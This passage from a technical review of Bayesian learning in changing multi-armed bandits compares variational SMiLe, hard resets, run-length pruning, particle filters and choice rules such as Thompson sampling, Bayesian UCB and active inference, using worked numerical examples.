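Part of the delay appears at the first failure, when both learners have the same γ. In the exact mixture, the reset belief Beta(1,2) has a weight of 0.208 in the mean. In variational SMiLe, a belief's weight in the mean also depends on its total count. Beta(1,2) has a total count of three and Beta(9,2) has eleven, so the reset belief's effective weight falls to 0.067. The more evidence the learner has collected before a change, the more weight the old belief has in this average.

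The larger problem is that a single Beta distribution can't represent both a changed arm and an unchanged one. After two failures, the exact belief has a peak around 0.8, for the case where nothing has changed, and another region of high density near zero, for the case where the arm has become bad. It assigns a 0.25 chance to the reward probability being below 0.2. Variational SMiLe's belief has a single peak around 0.75 and assigns that range a chance of about 0.0005.

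Averaging logarithms removes the low values of θ because it amounts to multiplying the two densities together, each raised to the power of its weight. A value that is nearly impossible under one belief therefore stays nearly impossible under the average. An ordinary average of densities keeps any value that is plausible under either belief, so the exact learner can keep a small probability that the arm is bad, which further failures then increase. In variational SMiLe, each failure only moves the single hump a little lower, and the odds in favour of a change on the first failure cannot build up.

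A larger m makes the rule adapt faster. In the exact update, m has to equal ρ/(1 − ρ), which is 1/19 in the example, but Liakoni and colleagues treat it as a free parameter in variational SMiLe and tune it to each environment. With m = 1/4, the three failures would lower the mean to 0.47. But the learner would also keep discarding good evidence during stable periods. When the arm is doing well, at Beta(9,1), a success would move the counts 12% of the way back to the prior instead of 2.8%.

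Liakoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have only simulations to show that the log-average ends up close to the exact belief, except in the trivial cases where changes never happen or happen on every trial.

### The original SMiLe rule

Variational SMiLe adapts an earlier rule that doesn't assume any particular change process. Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, started from the idea that learning should make an observation less surprising if it occurs again. Taken to the extreme, this would mean believing only the latest outcome. They therefore limit how far the new belief may move from the old one, and look for the belief within that limit that makes the outcome least surprising. The solution is

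new belief(θ) ∝ (probability of the outcome at θ)^γ × (old belief(θ))^(1 − γ)

If the limit is zero, γ is 0 and the belief doesn't change. If the limit is large enough, γ is 1 and the belief depends only on the latest outcome. Between these extremes, a more surprising outcome raises the limit and so raises γ.

Their measure of surprise, unlike S, compares the learner's current belief with that of a naive observer who started from a uniform distribution and saw only the latest outcome. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a Beta(9,1) belief, it is 3.44 after a failure and 0.73 after a success. The method doesn't require knowing how often changes occur, but it does need a parameter for how readily the learner should revise its beliefs.

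For binary outcomes, the original rule gives a_t = (1 − γ)a_(t−1) + γ(1 + y_t), and b follows the same pattern. This rule multiplies the new outcome by γ, whereas variational SMiLe adds it in full, and the difference is large when γ is small. With γ = 0.208, the original rule would turn Beta(9,1) into Beta(7.33, 1.21) after a failure, with mean 0.859. That is higher than the 0.818 from ordinary counting because, although the learner shrinks its old counts, it records only about a fifth of the failure.

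Liakoni and colleagues corrected this by keeping the new belief as close as possible to the belief an ordinary update would give, subject to a maximum distance from the reset belief. The maximum distance shrinks as S rises, so a surprising outcome moves the new belief towards the reset belief, and an expected outcome leaves it close to the result of ordinary counting.

Faraji and colleagues also point out that if the limit jumped from low to high at some level of surprise, instead of rising smoothly, the learner would make an all-or-nothing choice between keeping its old belief and relying on the latest observation.

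### Hard resets

A hard reset keeps either all the evidence or none of it. The learner counts outcomes as if nothing had changed until a test signals a change, then discards its evidence and starts again from the prior.

For binary rewards, the test should use the accumulated probability of a change since the last reset, because γ_t can stay low throughout. Suppose the learner in the example resets when that probability passes one half. The first failure raises it to 0.208, so the learner adds the failure to its counts and has a mean of 0.818. The second raises it to 0.534, so the learner resets and its mean becomes 0.5. After the third failure, the belief is Beta(1,2), with mean 0.333. These last two means are close to the exact values of 0.490 and 0.319, and much closer than those of variational SMiLe.

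The learner could also keep the outcomes that set off the alarm. After the second failure, the most probable time for a change is the first failure, so restarting from there would give Beta(1,3), with mean 0.25. One more failure would lower the mean to 0.2. This is well below the exact mean because the learner treats the change as certain, while the exact learner still assigns a probability of 0.217 to no change.

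The learner can't undo a hard reset, so after a false alarm it has to relearn what the eight successes had taught it. If the change model is right, a learner in this position that resets after the second failure does so wrongly 47% of the time. With a threshold of 0.75, it would wait for the third failure and be wrong 22% of the time. A soft reset discards far less after a single unlucky failure. Variational SMiLe reduces the total of the two counts from 10 to 9.33, whereas a hard reset reduces it to 2.

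Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. The table illustrates this trade-off with the simplest test, which signals a change after a set number of failures in a row. It gives the average number of trials until the alarm for an arm that starts with a reward probability of 0.9.

| Failures in a row needed | Arm stays at 0.9 (false alarm) | Arm drops to 0.5 | Arm drops to 0.1 |
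|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 110 | 6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 14 | 3.7 |

Each additional failure required makes false alarms about ten times rarer. If the arm has dropped to 0.1, requiring one more failure delays detection by little more than one trial. If it has dropped to 0.5, going from two failures to three more than doubles the delay. No single threshold suits both cases, and a learner rarely knows in advance how large a change will be.

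The right threshold also depends on how often changes occur. If the arm changes every 20 trials on average, a false alarm every 110 trials does little harm. If it changes once in 1,000 trials, the same test raises about nine false alarms for every real change, and the learner spends much of its time re-estimating rewards that haven't changed. Some restart tests have proven limits on regret, but they involve the same tradeoff between resetting early on weak evidence and losing reward by keeping an outdated belief for longer.

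## What is lost through approximation or a wrong change model?

Exact inference needs a list of run lengths that grows with every trial, and it is exact only if rewards change the way the learner assumes. In practice, a learner has to cap its memory and usually has to guess the change probability. It may also assume the wrong kind of change.

### Capping the list of run lengths

The simplest cap keeps the N most likely run lengths. On each trial, Liakoni and colleagues run the exact update, which adds one run length, then delete the entry with the smallest weight and rescale the rest. The result is exact until the list is full. The table applies this method to the example of a Beta(9,1) belief followed by three failures, with ρ = 0.05.

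| Mean belief | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact update | 0.717 | 0.490 | 0.319 |
| Two run lengths | 0.717 | 0.504 | 0.326 |
| Variational SMiLe | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.623 |
| One run length | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.692 |

Keeping two run lengths almost reproduces the exact answer. After the first failure, the learner already holds the two explanations that matter (no change, and a change on that failure), and later failures shift weight from one to the other. With one run length, the learner does no better than ordinary counting, because a reset would have to outweigh the old run length on a single trial. That requires γ_t to exceed one half, and here it never exceeds 0.208.

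The example favors the two-entry list because it starts with only one entry. In a longer game, the list is already full when a change happens, and the new run length usually starts with a small weight. Deleting the entry with the smallest weight can then remove the correct run length before enough outcomes have arrived to raise its weight.

Stratified resampling gives low-weight entries a chance of being kept. Fearnhead and Liu proposed it for run lengths, and Mellor and Shapiro use it in their bandit algorithms because it guarantees a limit on memory. To cut the list to M entries, the learner finds the threshold κ for which the sum of min(1, weight/κ) over all entries equals M. It leaves entries with weights above κ unchanged, keeps each of the others with probability weight/κ, and sets the weight of those it keeps to κ. Each entry's expected new weight equals its old weight, so the procedure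 has no systematic bias against new run lengths. Among unbiased schemes, it has the smallest expected squared change in the weights.

After the three failures, the exact list has weights of 0.217, 0.628, 0.106 and 0.049. Cutting it to three entries requires κ = 0.155. The first two entries keep their weights, and only one of the last two is kept, with its weight raised to 0.155. It is the entry with weight 0.106 68% of the time and the entry with weight 0.049 32% of the time. A single random number determines all such choices, which ensures that exactly M entries remain.

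In a particle filter, each particle is one guess at the whole history of changes, although the learner needs to store only the belief that follows from it. When an outcome arrives, the filter multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the outcome under that particle's belief, allowing for a possible change on that trial. It then computes γ_t for each particle and resets the particle with that probability. A reset replaces the particle's belief with the prior updated by the latest outcome alone. Each particle makes hard resets at random moments, but the average over many particles approximates the exact soft reset.

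With 20 particles in the example, about four reset after the first failure. These then gain weight because further failures are more probable under their beliefs. Reweighting has no effect with a single particle, which has a 63% chance of not resetting during the three failures, although the exact probability that nothing has changed is only 21.7%.

### How far the approximations fall from the exact answer

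Liakoni and colleagues compared these methods in two simulated estimation tasks. In the first, the learner estimates the hidden average of a stream of numbers. After each change, the new average is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the numbers scatter around it with a standard deviation σ between 0.1 and 5. The change probability ρ ranged from 0.1 down to 0.0001. They ran each of the 30 combinations of σ and ρ ten times, for 100,000 steps when ρ was 0.005 or more and for 1,000,000 steps when it was lower, so that even the rarest changes occurred often enough to measure.

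Each method's score was its mean squared error minus that of exact inference. Exact inference has the lowest possible expected squared error, so this excess is also the average squared distance between the approximate and exact estimates. In its worst setting, the filter with 20 particles had an excess of 0.033, or a typical distance of 0.18 from the exact estimate. Stratified resampling with 20 entries had an excess of 0.061 in its worst setting, or a typical distance of 0.25.

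The particle filter did worst with very noisy numbers and very rare changes (σ = 5, ρ = 0.0001). Stratified resampling did worst with precise numbers and frequent changes (σ = 0.1, ρ = 0.1), where adding entries increased its error. Liakoni and colleagues found that small errors from the resampling step could accumulate. Keeping the 20 likeliest run lengths worked very well with precise numbers, but much less well with noisy numbers and rare changes. Liakoni and colleagues suggest that random deletion may help in that case, which is consistent with the risk of always deleting the weakest entry.

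In the second task, the learner estimates the probabilities of five possible outcomes, which is closer to a bandit with binary rewards. Stratified resampling had the higher worst-case excess error in the first task, but here its worst excess error over 42 combinations of settings was about 0.00008, compared with 0.0048 for the particle filter. Neither task alone would have been a safe basis for choosing between the two methods.

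Among the methods that store only one belief, variational SMiLe was the best across the two tasks. In the task with numbers, it tied for first place in this group with a rule from research on human learning that doesn't apply to categories. In the task with five categories, only the three methods with 20 entries did better. Keeping only the most likely run length was far worse, with an excess of up to 0.53. Variational SMiLe was sometimes slightly more accurate than the particle filter shortly after a change, but its error was slightly higher later in the stable period.

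This seems to conflict with the three-failure example, in which variational SMiLe lagged far behind. One reason for the difference is that Liakoni and colleagues tuned m separately for each environment, using three trial runs, whereas the example fixes it at 1/19. A larger m partly makes up for the weak response to repeated failures. Another reason is that their scores average over whole runs. When changes are rare, most of a run is stable, and a slow response does little harm there. The other methods also had an advantage, since they were given the true change probability.

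The learner in these tasks also sees every outcome, which a bandit learner does not. In a bandit, overestimating the worst of ten arms may not matter, but a small error about the two best arms can lead to the wrong choice. Squared error also measures only the error in the belief's mean, while Thompson sampling draws from the whole distribution, and variational SMiLe's distribution can differ from the exact one much more than its mean does.

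### Assuming the wrong change probability

A learner rarely knows the change probability ρ in advance. The next table shows the exact update for the example with ρ set to 0.005 and 0.2 instead of 0.05.

| Assumed ρ | Mean after 1 failure | Mean after 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.806 | 0.574 |
| 0.05 | 0.717 | 0.319 |
| 0.2 | 0.549 | 0.252 |

Assuming that changes are rarer than they are delays the response only slightly. With ρ = 0.005, the mean falls below one half after four failures instead of two. The initial odds of a change are about ten times lower, but each further failure multiplies the odds that a change occurred at the first failure by about three, so two more failures make up most of the difference. Assuming that changes are more frequent than they are does more harm when the first failure was bad luck. With ρ = 0.2, that failure lowers the mean from 0.9 to 0.549.

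Liakoni and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong change probability. They set up each method for a change probability of 0.04 or 0.004, then ran it in environments with other change probabilities. When observations had little noise (σ = 0.1), methods set up for 0.04 lost little accuracy in environments with rarer changes, though stratified resampling lost the most. Methods set up for 0.004 became much less accurate when changes were more common. With little noise, it was therefore safer to overestimate the change probability, since a learner can rebuild its estimate from a few observations after an unnecessary reset.

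The results were different with noisy numbers (σ = 5). When the methods were set up for ρ = 0.004, the wrong ρ made no dramatic difference to exact inference and several of the approximations, and stratified resampling became one of the most robust methods. When they were set up for 0.04 and changes were rarer, two of the simplest methods, the original SMiLe rule and an averaging rule with a fixed rate of forgetting, did better than the rest. Liakoni and colleagues suggest that the averaging rule works best in so much noise when it forgets almost nothing, so its best forgetting rate hardly depends on ρ.

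In the tests, exact inference and the approximation that kept only the 20 most likely run lengths usually had the smallest errors. The particle filter and variational SMiLe had somewhat larger errors, but these varied less with the true change probability, so the performance of these two methods was easier to predict.

### Learning the change probability

The learner can also estimate ρ from experience. Mellor and Shapiro use a method by Wilson and colleagues (2010) that treats ρ like the reward probability of an arm. Each trial either brings a change or doesn't, so a Beta distribution can describe the learner's belief about how often changes happen. Starting from a uniform prior, if a changes have occurred in t trials, the probability of a change on the next trial is

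(a + 1) / (t + 2)

After four changes in 98 trials, for example, this gives 5/100, or 0.05.

The learner can't see the changes, so it doesn't know their number, a, and keeps a separate weight for every combination of run length and a. The update works as before, except that the formula above gives each combination its own change probability. A change restarts the run length and increases a by one; otherwise the run length grows by one and a stays the same. Combinations whose change count fits the outcomes better gain weight, so the learner gradually settles on a plausible ρ without committing to a particular set of change times.

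This makes the list much longer. After 100 trials, there are 100 possible run lengths but about 5,000 combinations of run length and change count. After 1,000 trials, there are about 500,000 combinations. Mellor and Shapiro again use stratified resampling to limit the list, and test the resulting algorithms on simulated and recorded bandit data.

Even a learner that could see every change would need many changes to estimate the change probability ρ well. With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 trials contain about 50 changes, which would give an estimate of about 0.051 with a standard deviation of 0.007. With ρ = 0.001, 1,000 trials contain about one change, which would give an estimate of 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.0014. The prior for ρ therefore matters most when changes are rare. If each arm has its own change probability, as Mellor and Shapiro assume in their per-arm version, the learner must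 estimate each one separately, and it gets little evidence about an arm it seldom plays.

Liakoni and colleagues suggest reducing computation by adjusting ρ only occasionally, such as after every ten detected changes. This depends on detecting changes reliably, which is hard with binary rewards. Mellor and Shapiro also considered adjusting the change probability by gradient descent, but in their initial tests this did not work particularly well when the method adjusted it on every trial.

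### Matching the model to the kind of change

A correct ρ doesn't help if the rest of the change model is wrong. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) sets out what a learner should track in different environments. Run lengths are suitable if old conditions never return and the learner knows how often new ones begin. If it doesn't know how often they begin, it should also count changes. If old conditions do return, it needs to track which past observations belong with the current ones, even if they are far apart in time.

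### Drift instead of jumps

If reward probabilities drift instead of jumping, every past outcome is out of date, but the most recent ones only slightly. A learner that expects jumps can cope by giving more weight to short run lengths, which in effect averages recent outcomes.

*BAM* (Nassar, Brennan and colleagues, 2022) tested run-length inference, which assumes sudden changes, on a success probability that rose and fell smoothly between 0.2 and 0.8 every 100 steps. The learner saw 15 binary outcomes per step. With ρ = 0.01, its estimate followed the probability fairly well, but slightly late. Ordinary Bayesian counting settled near the long-run average and became extremely confident in it, although the true probability was usually different. The wrong change model therefore did far less harm than assuming no change, at least with 15 outcomes per step. A bandit learner gets one outcome per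 trial, so its delay would be longer.

Some models allow for both drift and jumps. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, describe many existing methods in terms of the same few choices, including how to represent changes and what to believe after one. They then combine two of these methods into a new rule. It computes the probability ν that the current run is continuing. If ν is above a threshold, the learner moves its belief part of the way back to the prior:

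new mean = ν × old mean + (1 − ν) × prior mean

If ν is at or below the threshold, the learner resets completely, so a likely change leads to a hard reset, while a possible but less likely one leads to a soft reset.

A test of the new rule used 31,912 hourly records of electricity demand and a small neural network that predicted demand one hour ahead from the weather. Each method was tuned on the first 300 records. Demand patterns changed abruptly around 7 March 2020, probably because of Covid lockdown rules. The new rule and a pure drift model, which adds a little uncertainty to the belief at every step, adapted fastest and kept their errors low. A method that only made complete resets adapted more slowly.

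The resetting method in that comparison kept only one run length, so the result is weaker evidence against run-length inference than it seems. As the three-failure example shows, a learner that keeps one run length can miss a change it would easily detect with two. The result does show that a drift model can handle an abrupt change well if its belief stays wide enough for new rewards to shift it.

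### Outliers

Some surprising observations are one-off events that don't help predict future ones. Under the change model, the best explanation for an extreme outlier may be two changes, one just before it and one just after. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) addresses this problem by giving each observation its own variance. This turns the normal distribution into a t-distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme observations more likely.

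The noise distribution can have a large effect on the change probability. In Foucault and Meyniel's snowball task, a landing point four standard deviations away has an S of about 250 and raises the change probability to 0.93. If the landing points instead follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, S is 5 and the change probability rises only to 0.21. The learner then waits for another snowball in the same area before it concludes that the thrower has moved. This protects it from outliers but delays its response to real changes.

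*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2023) still keeps a belief for each run length, but it replaces the usual likelihood in the update with a measure of fit that can give less weight to extreme observations. With suitable weights, the method is provably robust to outliers, and the learner can still compute its beliefs with simple formulas.

Liakoni and colleagues point out that surprise has the opposite role when an improbable observation is more likely to be a one-off outlier than a sign of lasting change. A high surprise S should then make the learner ignore the new observation instead of its past evidence. They report that the same formula for γ applies, but γ now determines how far the learner disregards the new observation.

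With binary rewards, a single outcome can't be an extreme outlier, but a short burst of misleading outcomes, such as three failures during a temporary fault, poses an equivalent problem. Heavier tails don't help, because each failure is unremarkable and only the sequence is unusual. The exact learner can still recover once the fault ends, unlike a learner that has made a hard reset.

### One arm changes, but the learner suspects them all

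If a learner assumes that changes are global when each arm actually changes on its own, the three failures on the first arm also reduce its confidence in every other arm. For example, the learner's belief about a second arm might be Beta(60,40), with mean 0.6. After the three failures, the probability that all arms changed during those trials is 0.783 under the global model. The second arm's mean falls to 0.522, and 78% of its Thompson draws come from the uniform prior, although the learner has seen no new outcome from it. Under a per-arm model, the probability that the second arm changed over the three trials is only 0.143, and its mean falls only to 0.586.

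The opposite mistake, assuming per-arm changes when changes are global, makes the learner too confident in the second arm's record. The learner gives that arm the same 0.143 probability of having changed, when the correct figure is 0.783. It may then switch to the second arm, whose good record is also out of date, and discover this only after several failures.

A per-arm model also wastes evidence when all arms change together, because it estimates the time of the last change separately for each arm. In a two-arm example with global changes, Mellor and Shapiro found that the global algorithm appeared to locate the changes more accurately, though the per-arm version still did reasonably well. Real changes may also affect several arms at once but not all of them. Mellor and Shapiro note that models with more complicated links between arms can quickly require too much computation.

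### Rewards that return to old values

If old reward values return, a reset discards knowledge that the learner could have reused. Liakoni and colleagues illustrate this with the friend who walks to the coffee shop. If the new bridge closes for repairs, she returns to the old route, and her old arrival times become useful for prediction again.

Reversing the running example shows how much this knowledge can help. Suppose an arm has a Beta(1,9) belief and then succeeds three times in a row. With ρ = 0.05, the standard change model raises the mean to 0.681. If the learner instead knows that the arm alternates between reward probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and was last at 0.1, the same change probability and three successes raise the mean to 0.877. The mean rises further because the learner only has to work out which of two known values applies.

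Nassar and colleagues designed Bayes with Adaptive Memory for environments like this, and the learner doesn't need to know the possible values. It stores all past observations and gives each one a weight of 0 or 1 whenever new data arrive. It then builds its belief from the original prior, the observations with weight 1, and the new data. Setting all the weights to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting them all to 0 gives a complete reset. Other choices can bring back evidence from an old period while leaving out everything since.

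The learner chooses the weights that make the new data most probable, minus a penalty for moving far from the original prior:

score = log(probability of the new data) − λ √(2 × KL divergence between the resulting prior and the original one)

Twenty stored observations allow about a million possible selections, so the learner adds one observation at a time. It picks the one that raises the score most and stops when no addition would raise the score.

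Selecting remembered data this way works poorly if the new data consist of a single success or failure. Suppose the memory holds eight successes and three failures, and the original prior is uniform. If the next outcome is a success, the best selection without a penalty is all eight successes and no failures, which gives Beta(10,1) after the update. If it is a failure, the best selection is the three failures, which gives Beta(1,5). One outcome therefore determines whether the mean is 0.91 or 0.17. A penalty with λ = 0.1, the strength that Nassar and colleagues used in their drifting-probability test, doesn't change either selection. They acknowledge that the method can overfit discrete data, and that an informative prior over the weights matters more when there are few new data. A binary bandit would need to use a stronger penalty or collect outcomes in batches.

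The method does well when each batch contains a lot of information. In one test, a controller had to swing up a pole on a moving cart while the simulated gravity changed between the values for Earth, Mars and Neptune. When a familiar value returned, the learner with memory recovered much faster than one that reset its belief after each detected change. It performed about as well when it searched its memory only after detecting a change, which cut the searches from 60 to about five.

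Nassar and colleagues also tested the method in bandits with 10 and 50 arms. Each arm switched between two values at its own times, and rewards had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their algorithm combines the memory with UCB. If the latest reward is more probable under the arm's current belief than under the prior (S below 1), the learner uses Thompson sampling with the remembered beliefs on the next trial. Otherwise, it uses UCB.

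With both 10 and 50 arms, this combination had lower regret than plain UCB, plain Thompson sampling, Thompson sampling with steady forgetting, and Mellor and Shapiro's run-length method. The results are averages over five sets of arms, with five runs on each set. The run-length method had low regret with 10 arms, but with 50 it returned to its prior too often to perform well.

The test favours memory because every change returns an arm to one of two earlier values. It also doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of exploration. The winning algorithm could fall back on UCB, while the run-length and forgetting methods used only Thompson sampling. Plain UCB did better than plain Thompson sampling in the same test, so a run-length learner with the same UCB fallback would have been a fairer comparison.

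Reusing old evidence also brings back the storage problem that the fixed-memory methods were meant to solve. Nassar and colleagues keep every observation and leave a more compact memory to future work. A learner with limited memory would have to choose which past conditions to store without knowing which will return.

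## Which arm should the learner choose when unseen arms may have changed too?

A bandit learner sees outcomes only from the arms it plays, but the other arms can change at any time. The change model determines how quickly past outcomes become less informative about an arm's current rewards. The choice rule determines how often the learner plays arms it has become unsure about, and under some rules it does so far too often.

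### Beliefs about unplayed arms

Suppose each arm changes independently with probability ρ per trial. An unplayed arm keeps its reward probability for n trials with probability (1 − ρ)^n. Otherwise it has changed at least once, and the learner knows nothing about the new value beyond the prior. Its belief after n trials without a play is therefore

(1 − ρ)^n × old belief + [1 − (1 − ρ)^n] × prior

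With ρ = 0.05, the old belief has a weight of 0.95 after one trial, 0.49 after 14 and 0.08 after 50. The mean moves towards the prior mean at the same rate. After 14 trials, the mean of an arm left at Beta(9,1) has fallen from 0.9 to 0.695, and the mean of an arm left at Beta(1,11) has risen from 0.083 to 0.297. The number and timing of the changes don't matter, because each one resets the belief to the prior. The learner can therefore merge all the run lengths that began since the last play into one entry.

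This fading leads the learner to explore again without any rule that forces it to. In an earlier example, a learner had seen one arm fail ten times and knew that another succeeded 60% of the time. With fixed rewards, a Thompson draw for the failed arm exceeds 0.6 about once in 24,000 trials. If that arm can change with probability 0.05 per trial, the chance is one in 50 on the next trial and one in five after 14 trials without a play. The learner has a better than even chance of trying the arm within nine trials. Some restart algorithms instead schedule extra plays of every arm, and *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017) mentions a popular belief that strong guarantees require sampling all arms at least on the order of √T times.

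One exploratory play can be informative. If the learner tries the arm after 14 trials and it succeeds, the probability that it has changed rises from 0.51 to 0.86, and the estimated mean rises to 0.60. If it fails, the old belief regains some of its weight, the estimated mean drops to 0.17, and the learner usually goes back to the better arm.

A learner that stores a single Beta distribution per arm takes longer to return to an arm it has stopped playing. Suppose it moves an unplayed arm's counts 5% of the way back to the prior on each trial, as variational SMiLe would. After 14 trials, Beta(1,11) has become Beta(1,5.9), and a draw from it has a 0.005 probability of exceeding 0.6, compared with 0.205 for the exact mixture. It takes 34 trials before the learner has probably tried the arm again, compared with nine for the exact mixture.

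How fast the learner should let its old beliefs about an arm fade depends on how that arm changes while unplayed. *Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Episodic Restless Bandit Problems* (2019) considers arms that follow one random process while the learner plays them and another while it doesn't. In a rested bandit, unplayed arms don't change, so the learner's old beliefs about them should keep their full weight.

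### How one surprise can reopen every arm

If changes are global, failures on the played arm also make the learner less sure of its beliefs about the other arms, as in the earlier example with three failures, and successes make it more sure. Under per-arm changes with ρ = 0.05, an arm that has gone unplayed for 14 trials has changed with probability 0.51, whatever the other arms have done. Under global changes, a very long run of successes on the favourite lowers that probability to about 0.12. A learner that assumes global changes therefore explores little while its favourite does well, and much more once the favourite starts to fail.

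Variational SMiLe handles global changes by applying the same soft reset to every arm. This makes the learner less certain about unplayed arms but barely changes its estimates of their mean rewards. In the running example, a second arm starts at Beta(60,40). After the three failures on the first arm, the second arm's total count falls from 100 to 66, but its mean stays at 0.60. Under the exact update, its mean falls to 0.522.

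### When an improved arm is still missed

The learner's belief about a neglected arm fades only as far as the prior, so the prior limits how often the learner returns to that arm. If the favourite is known to succeed 90% of the time and the prior is uniform, a Thompson draw for a long-neglected arm beats it on 10% of trials. If the prior is Beta(1,4), so that most new arms are bad, this happens on only one trial in 10,000. With that prior and changes every 20 trials on average, an arm that improves to a 95% success rate will almost certainly have changed again before the learner tries it. The learner's choices are still consistent with its model, in which such improvements are very rare.

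A global learner can also miss a change that hardly affects the arm it plays most. Suppose every arm changes at once, and that arm's mean reward falls from 0.9 to 0.85 while a rarely played arm's rises from 0.1 to 0.95. The outcomes the learner sees look much the same, so it has little reason to try other arms.

The risk is greatest for methods that monitor only the arm they play. In *A Change-Detection Based Thompson Sampling Framework for Non-Stationary Bandits* (2020), the learner explores for a set number of trials after each detected change, then plays the arm with the best average until it detects another change. During that time, it can't detect an improvement in a different arm.

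Mellor and Shapiro tested whether tracking unplayed arms helps by comparing their per-arm algorithm with a variant that updates only the arm it plays. In a simulation with per-arm changes, the variant chose a wrong arm about 67,000 times in a million trials, against 13,000 for the full algorithm. The difference nearly disappeared on the artificial website problems of a 2006 competition, where the totals were 37,400 and 39,600. Rewards in that competition mostly rose and fell periodically, a pattern neither version was designed for.

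Having many arms causes the opposite problem. Suppose the favourite again succeeds 90% of the time and the beliefs about all other arms have faded to a uniform prior. With ten arms, at least one of the other nine draws beats the favourite on 61% of trials. With 80 arms, that rises to more than 99.9%, so a Thompson learner almost never plays its favourite. The learner's beliefs may be entirely correct, in which case the choice rule needs to change.

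### Three choice rules with the same beliefs

Marković and colleagues compared three choice rules. All their learners used variational SMiLe with global changes and knew ρ, so differences in regret had to come from the choice rule.

**Optimistic Thompson sampling** draws a value from each arm's belief, but replaces any draw below the arm's expected reward with that expected reward. With a uniform prior, the expected reward is μ + ρ(½ − μ), where μ is the mean of the belief before the possible change. For an arm at Beta(9,1) with ρ = 0.05, this is 0.88. If the only alternative is an arm the learner has never tried, ordinary Thompson sampling tries it with probability 0.12, and the optimistic version with probability 0.07, because the optimistic version never uses a value below 0.88 for the first arm.

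**Bayesian UCB** ranks arms by a high percentile of the learner's belief about each arm's mean reward. The value at that percentile is higher for an uncertain arm than for a well-known one with the same estimated mean. On trial t, it uses the 1 − 1/t quantile, which is the 95th percentile on trial 20 and the 99.9th on trial 1,000. The percentile depends on the total number of trials so far, so it keeps rising even if the rewards have just changed.

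**Active inference** comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to explain how humans and animals act under uncertainty. It assigns each action an "expected free energy" and picks the action for which this is lowest. For a bandit, that means choosing the arm with the highest value of

expected log preference for the outcome + expected information gain

The preference is a probability distribution over outcomes, proportional to e^λ for a success and e^(−λ) for a failure. With λ = 0.5, for example, it gives success a probability of 0.73. The information gain is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's belief after the outcome and its belief before. A larger λ gives reward more weight relative to information.

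When ρ is small and the learner has some data, the sum ranks arms in nearly the same order as the score

2λμ + 1/(2ν)

where ν = a + b is the total count of the arm's Beta distribution. The first term arises because the log preferences for success and failure differ by 2λ. The second is approximately half the variance of the belief, μ(1 − μ)/(ν + 1), times the curvature of the outcome's entropy, 1/[μ(1 − μ)]. The mean cancels out, so only the amount of evidence matters.

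The table shows how failures change the score in the running example. It compares the trusted arm with one the learner has never tried, using λ = 0.5 and the variational SMiLe beliefs.

| | Before the failures | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the trusted arm | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.749 | 0.674 |
| Score of the untried arm | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

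The learner stays with the trusted arm after the first failure and leaves it after the second, when the two scores are very close. With λ = 0.1, the scores would have been 0.23 and 0.35 before any failure, so the learner would have left then.

With a uniform prior, the information bonus starts at 0.25 and shrinks with every play. Unlike the bonus in UCB, it doesn't grow with time. Exploration increases again only when a belief reset lowers ν, so this choice rule depends heavily on the learner's ability to notice changes. The rule also takes little computation, since it needs no percentiles or random draws. In the reported timings with ten arms, a decision took 0.034 milliseconds, compared with almost one millisecond for each of the other two rules.

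### What the comparison found

Marković and colleagues used 10, 20, 40 or 80 arms and change probabilities of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They averaged each result over 1,000 simulated learners, each with its own sequence of changes, and showed the regret rate over 5,000 trials.

In the first set of tests, one arm had an average reward of 0.5 + ε and all the others had an average reward of 0.5. At each change, the advantage moved to a different arm. With ε = 0.1, active inference had the lowest regret rate for every number of arms and every change probability. Its lead shrank as the number of arms or the change probability rose. The same pattern appeared with 40 arms and values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2.

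No method can do very well on the hardest of these problems. It takes about 150 plays, on average, of an arm with reward probability 0.6 before the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.5 by 20 to 1. With 80 arms and a change every 25 trials, the learner can't even try every arm once before the best arm changes, so all sensible rules perform close to random choice.

In the second set of tests, every arm got a new reward probability from the uniform distribution at each change. Active inference's lead grew as the problems became harder. In the easiest case, with ten arms and ρ = 0.005, Bayesian UCB beat active inference with the approximate score and roughly matched it with the exact score. The authors expect active inference to fall further behind with fewer than ten arms and changes rarer than one in 1,000 trials. Bayesian UCB also beat optimistic Thompson sampling in almost all the changing environments.

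Active inference did poorly in long games without changes. With ten arms, it had lower regret than the other rules for about the first 10,000 trials, but then its regret grew faster than the logarithm of the number of trials. Some of the 1,000 learners had permanently settled on a wrong arm.

This can happen when the best arm's score falls below that of a worse arm. These tests used λ = 0.1, so a well-measured arm that pays 0.5 has a score of about 0.1. Another arm's score drops below 0.1 once it has had six more failures than successes. If the learner kept playing the best arm, which pays 0.6, the probability of ever reaching that point would be 9%. After switching away, the learner has almost no reason to return, because the scores of unplayed arms don't change. With λ = 0.5, two more failures than successes are enough, and the probability is 44%. In a changing environment, later resets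 give the abandoned arm another chance, which helps explain why larger values of λ worked better there.

Making λ decay over time or having the learner infer it did not fix the long-run problem. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the weight on information is large enough to keep the best available score from falling below zero, the regret on each trial is at most that weight times the information gained. When the unknown quantities are fixed, the learner can gain only a finite amount of information, so its total regret is at most the largest weight times its initial uncertainty. In the bandit score above, the weight is 1/(2λ). A learner stuck on the wrong arm gains almost no information while it keeps losing reward, so its weight is too small for the guarantee to apply. The limit on total regret also no longer holds when rewards keep changing, because each change gives the learner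 something new to learn.

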